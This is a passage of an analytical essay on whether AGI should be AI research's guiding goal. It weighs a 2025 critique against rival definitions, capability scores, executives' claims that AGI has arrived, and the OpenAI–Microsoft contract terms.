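The need for computing power also excludes people. Even leading universities have only a fraction of what large companies use, so the companies have more say over what the field works on. The authors think AGI makes this worse because current attempts to build it depend on enormous scale. But large companies would have commercial reasons to build large models even if nobody used the term, so it is unclear how much of the imbalance comes from pursuing AGI.

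### The recommendations and the case for a better definition

The authors recommend that researchers state their goals very specifically, so that others can judge whether a goal is worthwhile and whether a system has met it. They also want the field to pursue many goals by many routes, which could mean dividing computing resources more evenly among them. They want more people to help set goals, including users, experts from other fields, people affected by the results and the workers who label training data.

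This plan relies mainly on specific goals, which the authors expect to help with every trap except Normalized Exclusion. They offer no other remedy for Supercharging Bad Science or Generality Debt. They also address the obvious objection that, if vagueness causes most of the trouble, researchers could keep AGI as the goal and define it better.

The authors concede a good deal to this view. They accept that Morris and colleagues arguably reduce the Illusion of Consensus by separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. Morris and colleagues modelled their levels on the standards for automated driving. The authors allow that such standards could make values explicit, because they would have to specify which risks they address. The authors also say that they "cannot rule out" an account of AGI that avoids the traps.

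They still reject the objection, for three reasons:

- **Conflict with the recommendations.** People often favour AGI because they want one unifying vision for the field, whereas the authors want specific goals and many of them.
- **Hype.** However well someone defines AGI, "intelligence" and "generality" carry associations that encourage unscientific thinking. Interested parties can project utopias or disasters onto the term and use them to ask for more power and money.
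- **Human benefit.** People pursuing AGI often lose sight of human needs. If the field wants an overarching goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings".

The conflict with the recommendations is weaker than it looks. The authors defend their recommendations largely as ways to avoid the traps, so the conflict would matter much less if a better definition of AGI also avoided them. DeepMind's levels are fairly specific, so they conflict only with the recommendation to pursue many goals. But a field with many goals could include AGI, so this objection is at most a reason not to make AGI the only goal, and it gives no particular laboratory a reason to stop working on it.

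The point about hype is more persuasive because redefining AGI would not remove the term's existing associations. A researcher can define AGI carefully and still see the result reported as the arrival of a thinking machine. But this claim about how people respond to the term needs evidence.

### Whether talk of AGI makes the problems worse

Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the section on bad science "exists independently of AGI". The paper concedes this more generally by describing AGI as aggravating existing problems. The argument therefore depends on whether these problems are worse in work on AGI than they would be in similar work without it.

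The authors do not make that comparison. They cite a large literature showing that the problems exist in AI research, but they support the claim of additional harm with plausible mechanisms and individual examples. Some of the examples have little to do with AGI. Google's photo app was a narrow product, and it failed in 2015, well before the current interest in AGI. The study by Fei and colleagues fits the argument better because they presented their work as progress towards AGI, but a single study can't establish a pattern.

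To test part of the claim, researchers could give two groups of readers the same results, mention AGI in only one version, and ask both groups what the system can do. If the readers who saw the term credited the system with more abilities, that would be direct evidence that the term encourages hype. Comparing published papers would provide weaker evidence, because even if exaggeration were more common in papers about AGI, the reason might be that researchers who exaggerate are more likely to write about AGI.

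Until someone does this work, the case is strongest for problems that the term "AGI" could directly cause. Calling a system general could easily make specialists seem unnecessary, and leaving the goal undefined could easily make claims of progress hard to refute. AGI is a much less plausible cause of benchmark chasing, which rewards researchers whatever their goal.

### Human benefit as an alternative

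"Supporting and benefiting human beings" is no more specific a goal than AGI, because it leaves open which people should benefit and how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. Almost anyone can endorse it, which is how an Illusion of Consensus starts. OpenAI's charter already commits the company to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", so the phrase does not distinguish the authors' goal from that of a company whose definition of AGI they criticise.

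Part of the paper's answer is that it offers this goal only as a fallback, in case the field insists on having one. It also points out that researchers have established methods for finding out whether a technology meets the needs of particular users or patients. Where people disagree about what counts as a benefit, its authors hope that democratic deliberation could produce decisions that those affected would accept as legitimate.

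These are real advantages, but they depend on first choosing a group and a need. A hospital can test whether a system helps patients with a particular disease, and the test would be the same whether the hospital's larger aim was human benefit or AGI. Mitchell gave policymakers more practical advice than the slogan, suggesting they ask what a technology should be useful for and what its developers would have to demonstrate for each use. She had worked for a company that made assistive technology, where the aim was to help people and AGI was not a consideration.

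A vague goal may still be useful for coordination, because people with different ideas of AGI can share tools and funding and argue later about what they are aiming for. The authors' example of privacy suggests that a concept can remain useful while people dispute its meaning. In a footnote to their preprint, they accept that strong agreement on a goal may be crucial in some cases, such as responding to climate change, but they argue that AI researchers should not assume they need it. They were firmer in the plain-language summary on ICML's website, writing that if specificity and pluralism are the solutions, "we should avoid unifying north-star goals altogether".

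The climate comparison supports the 2025 paper's call for specific goals, since governments agreed on limits to warming in degrees. Its historical evidence is more mixed. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades while industry put its money into expert systems, which shows the danger of backing one approach. But a similar concentration on large neural networks later produced today's general-purpose models. A single goal also doesn't require a single approach. Chollet, for example, tried to use an AGI benchmark to diversify research.

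Most researchers also probably do not treat AGI as their north-star goal. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, published by Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio cited a poll of experts by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% preferred prioritizing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Blili-Hamelin acknowledged that AGI mostly influences the field informally, apart from a few companies that have written it into their charters. The paper's intended readers are researchers, many of whom may already agree with it, while the companies committed to AGI control much of the computing power.

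## Replies and events since: new definitions, rival goals and claims that AGI has arrived

In March 2025, Salvaggio restated the 2025 paper's argument in a Tech Policy Press article for policymakers. Salvaggio wrote as a co-author promoting the paper, but the article adds a good example of the Illusion of Consensus. The journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, began a conversation by describing AGI as a system that could do anything a person can do at a computer, only better. Their description then changed to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", then to systems that can do almost any cognitive task, and finally to systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio pointed out that calculators and automated telephone switchboards would fit the last description.

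The article also cites the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The responses date from early 2025, before the results of 2026. They also support a weaker claim than Salvaggio's headline, which said that most researchers did not believe AGI was imminent. The question was about one route to AGI, not about dates, and a researcher could doubt that scaling was enough while expecting new methods soon.

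Other researchers and critics made proposals about the same problem, which are better read as parallel work than as replies to the two ICML papers. Some wanted to drop the term "AGI", some wanted to define it properly, and some wanted to replace AGI with another goal.

### Rejecting the term

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, reject AGI altogether. Alex Hanna is a sociologist, and Emily Bender is a linguist who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper. They argue that talk of AGI leads officials to believe that a program good only at predicting words can also run social services or do science. They cite the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who said people need not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also argue that promises of AGI help companies obtain public money and avoid regulation. Their example is a ten-year ban on state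 AI laws, which the US House of Representatives had just passed.

The first argument has become less convincing. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, but that is a poor guide to the range of things the model can do afterwards. The political argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, because the case for regulating a system would be stronger if it could do most people's jobs.

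Hanna and Bender go further than Blili-Hamelin and co-authors, who accept that someone might produce an account of AGI that avoids their six traps. If people dropped the term "AGI", they would still need to talk about systems that match humans at most tasks, and any replacement term could become just as vague.

### A measurable definition

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make the term precise enough to measure. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To turn this into a score, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over many decades by giving people many different tests and analysing which results tend to rise and fall together.

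Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory and made each worth up to 10 points. The AGI score is the sum, and 100% means AGI. They divide each ability further. General knowledge, for example, has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a system by hand with the best material available at the time.

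They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
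| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These figures are now out of date, but with this method, two people who disagree about whether a new model is AGI can at least find out which abilities they disagree about. Altmeyer and colleagues had asked for definitions of this kind, and the score also addresses part of the complaint that AGI is too vague to test.

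The equal weights are still a choice about what matters. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, even though it could not remember what a colleague taught it the day before. Someone hiring an assistant might weight memory far more heavily than someone who wanted a proof checked.

It is also uncertain how well tests designed for people work on machines. Psychologists can infer a broad ability from a short test because people who do well on one task usually do well on related ones. An AI need not follow this pattern, a problem Chollet raised about skill at chess. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce but can't remove the problem by testing many narrow abilities separately. Their tests also leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so a score of 100% would not show that a system met OpenAI's definition.

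Max Tegmark and Gary Marcus are both among the paper's 33 authors. In 2023 they disagreed about whether the map inside Llama-2 was a world model. The new definition concerns only what a system can do, so they could both sign it without settling that question.

### A different goal, or a vague one that still helps

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose replacing AGI as the field's guiding goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence. They define this as a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is one of the four authors.

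They start from the claim that human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, yet a program on an ordinary computer can easily beat him. They argue that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it, and that people feel general because they don't notice the tasks they cannot do.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true because Hassabis and Musk are describing an idealised brain.

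Goldfeder and colleagues require a goal to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. They reject the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent because it describes human abilities as general. They reject OpenAI's definition because the list of tasks to test would keep growing. They reject Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every environment a computer can simulate.

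The case against feasibility relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. That average includes problems with no pattern in them, which nobody needs to solve. The theorem therefore counts against universal intelligence, but it doesn't rule out one system doing well at the far smaller range of tasks that people do. Goldfeder and colleagues also call DeepMind's definition infeasible, although DeepMind's levels require success only on most cognitive tasks.

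Their own goal has a natural measure, how fast a system learns something new, which makes it close to Chollet's. But someone must still decide which tasks are "important", which is as open to dispute as OpenAI's "economically valuable". It is also a single goal for the whole field, whereas Blili-Hamelin and co-authors want many.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, defended vague goals in June 2026. He argued that a vague destination can still give a clear direction from far away. Simple geometry shows why this is plausible. Seen from 1,000 km away, two towns 10 km apart differ in direction by at most about 0.6 degrees, so a traveller doesn't need to choose between them yet. Seen from 10 km away, the difference can be more than 50 degrees.

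When AI systems were poor at almost everything, the choice between definitions of AGI made little difference to what researchers should try next. This is a good answer to the objection that a vague goal cannot guide research, but not to the objection that the field should pursue several goals. It also becomes weaker as systems improve, and the definitions now suggest different next steps. Researchers would work on more efficient learning under Chollet's definition, long-term memory under the Hendrycks score, and professional work under OpenAI's charter.

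### Declaring that AGI has arrived

In March 2025, Margaret Mitchell told Hendrix that "people will declare that AGI has been achieved". She expected organisations to make this claim soon, if only because so much money had gone into AGI, and then to try to make money from the claim.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, made such a declaration a year later and repeated it in September 2026. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, in March he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. He made the second declaration in response to OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, which he said OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. In late August, between the two declarations, he played the milestone down, telling investors that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", as quoted in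 TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*. The qualification is odd, because "general" is supposed to mean covering most tasks.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more tentative. He discussed AGI in an interview recorded before Astra's launch, which Thompson (2026) published as *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), who summarised the interview for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports him as saying that either the previous model, Astra or the next model would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He himself thought "we're there".

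The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which supports AGI research, therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, even with tools. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. The society also listed ten tasks chosen by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

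The society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. ARC Prize had likewise warned that even a perfect score on its own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, would not prove that a system was AGI.

It also matters which system people are talking about. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. As the AGI Society pointed out, the proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not that Astra could have found it.

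Specialists disagreed about the claims because they define AGI differently. Musser interviewed several of them for *Scientific American* in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, as he and Peter Norvig had said in 2023. He separates generality from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while early language models were general because they would attempt almost anything, even though they did most things badly. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replied that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, which is close to Chollet's view. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, had used Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself.

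Mitchell was therefore right about the declarations. As she expected, both men also had a commercial interest in making them, though that doesn't make their claims false. The more serious problem is that nobody can check the claim without a threshold. Brockman could not say which of three models had crossed the line or would cross it, and no result from Astra could have shown he was wrong.

### AGI in a contract

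For several years the definition of AGI also affected the size of payments between OpenAI and Microsoft, its main early backer. According to Hanna and Bender, a leaked agreement between the companies defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

Accountants could check such a threshold, but it measures commercial success rather than ability. A narrow product might earn $100 billion if enough people bought it, and a far more capable system would earn nothing if its owner gave it away.

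The companies replaced this approach in October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI published, it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified that AGI had arrived. The panel could consider evidence other than profit, but it would have had to settle a question that researchers had never agreed on.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms again. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a capped share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, takes this to mean that the "until AGI" condition has been removed. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

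When Brockman spoke of AGI in September, the duration of these payments no longer depended on what counted as AGI. The two companies had strong reasons to define AGI well, and they tried a profit threshold and then a panel before settling on dates and a cap on payments. This somewhat supports the 2025 paper's advice to set specific terms, although the companies may have had other reasons for the change.

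### Mathematical proofs and practical tasks

The best evidence for aiming at generality comes from mathematics. General-purpose models produced several major results in 2026, including the Navier–Stokes solution. OpenAI set out to build one broadly capable system, and its models have solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades. These successes would be surprising if Blili-Hamelin and co-authors were right that pursuing AGI leads researchers away from worthwhile results.

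But mathematics is unusually well suited to the approach they recommend. The Navier–Stokes problem has an exact statement, people outside the AI companies chose it, and a computer can check a proposed proof line by line. A laboratory could pursue such problems without mentioning AGI. The successes therefore support building general-purpose systems more clearly than they support AGI as a goal for the whole field. Nobody knows what researchers would have achieved if they had divided the same computing power among many goals.

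The AGI Society also listed scores that OpenAI had reported for Astra on three tests that require AI agents to carry out tasks, not just answer questions. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, far below its 97.6% in mathematics.

Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, because some tests are harder than others. Still, Astra's mathematics score would have been a poor guide to how it did on AutomationBench, so it would be risky to treat any one benchmark as a measure of general ability. Employers could learn more by giving a system tasks from their own work and grading the results by hand, which might reveal weaknesses that a single score doesn't show, such as often relying on first attempts.

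This is the kind of evaluation Mitchell had recommended to policymakers. The agent scores don't settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, because a percentage alone doesn't show whether people paid to do the same work would do better.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Some companies have moved on to a new goal. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, says his company is now pursuing "superintelligence" and that it is "just around the corner" (Dellinger, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*). The word usually means AI that far exceeds people, but applying it still requires defining and measuring intelligence, which is difficult.

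Those difficulties could soon have practical consequences. Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that Altman and Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. To enforce such limits, the laboratories would have to agree on how to measure intelligence and what counts as a step.
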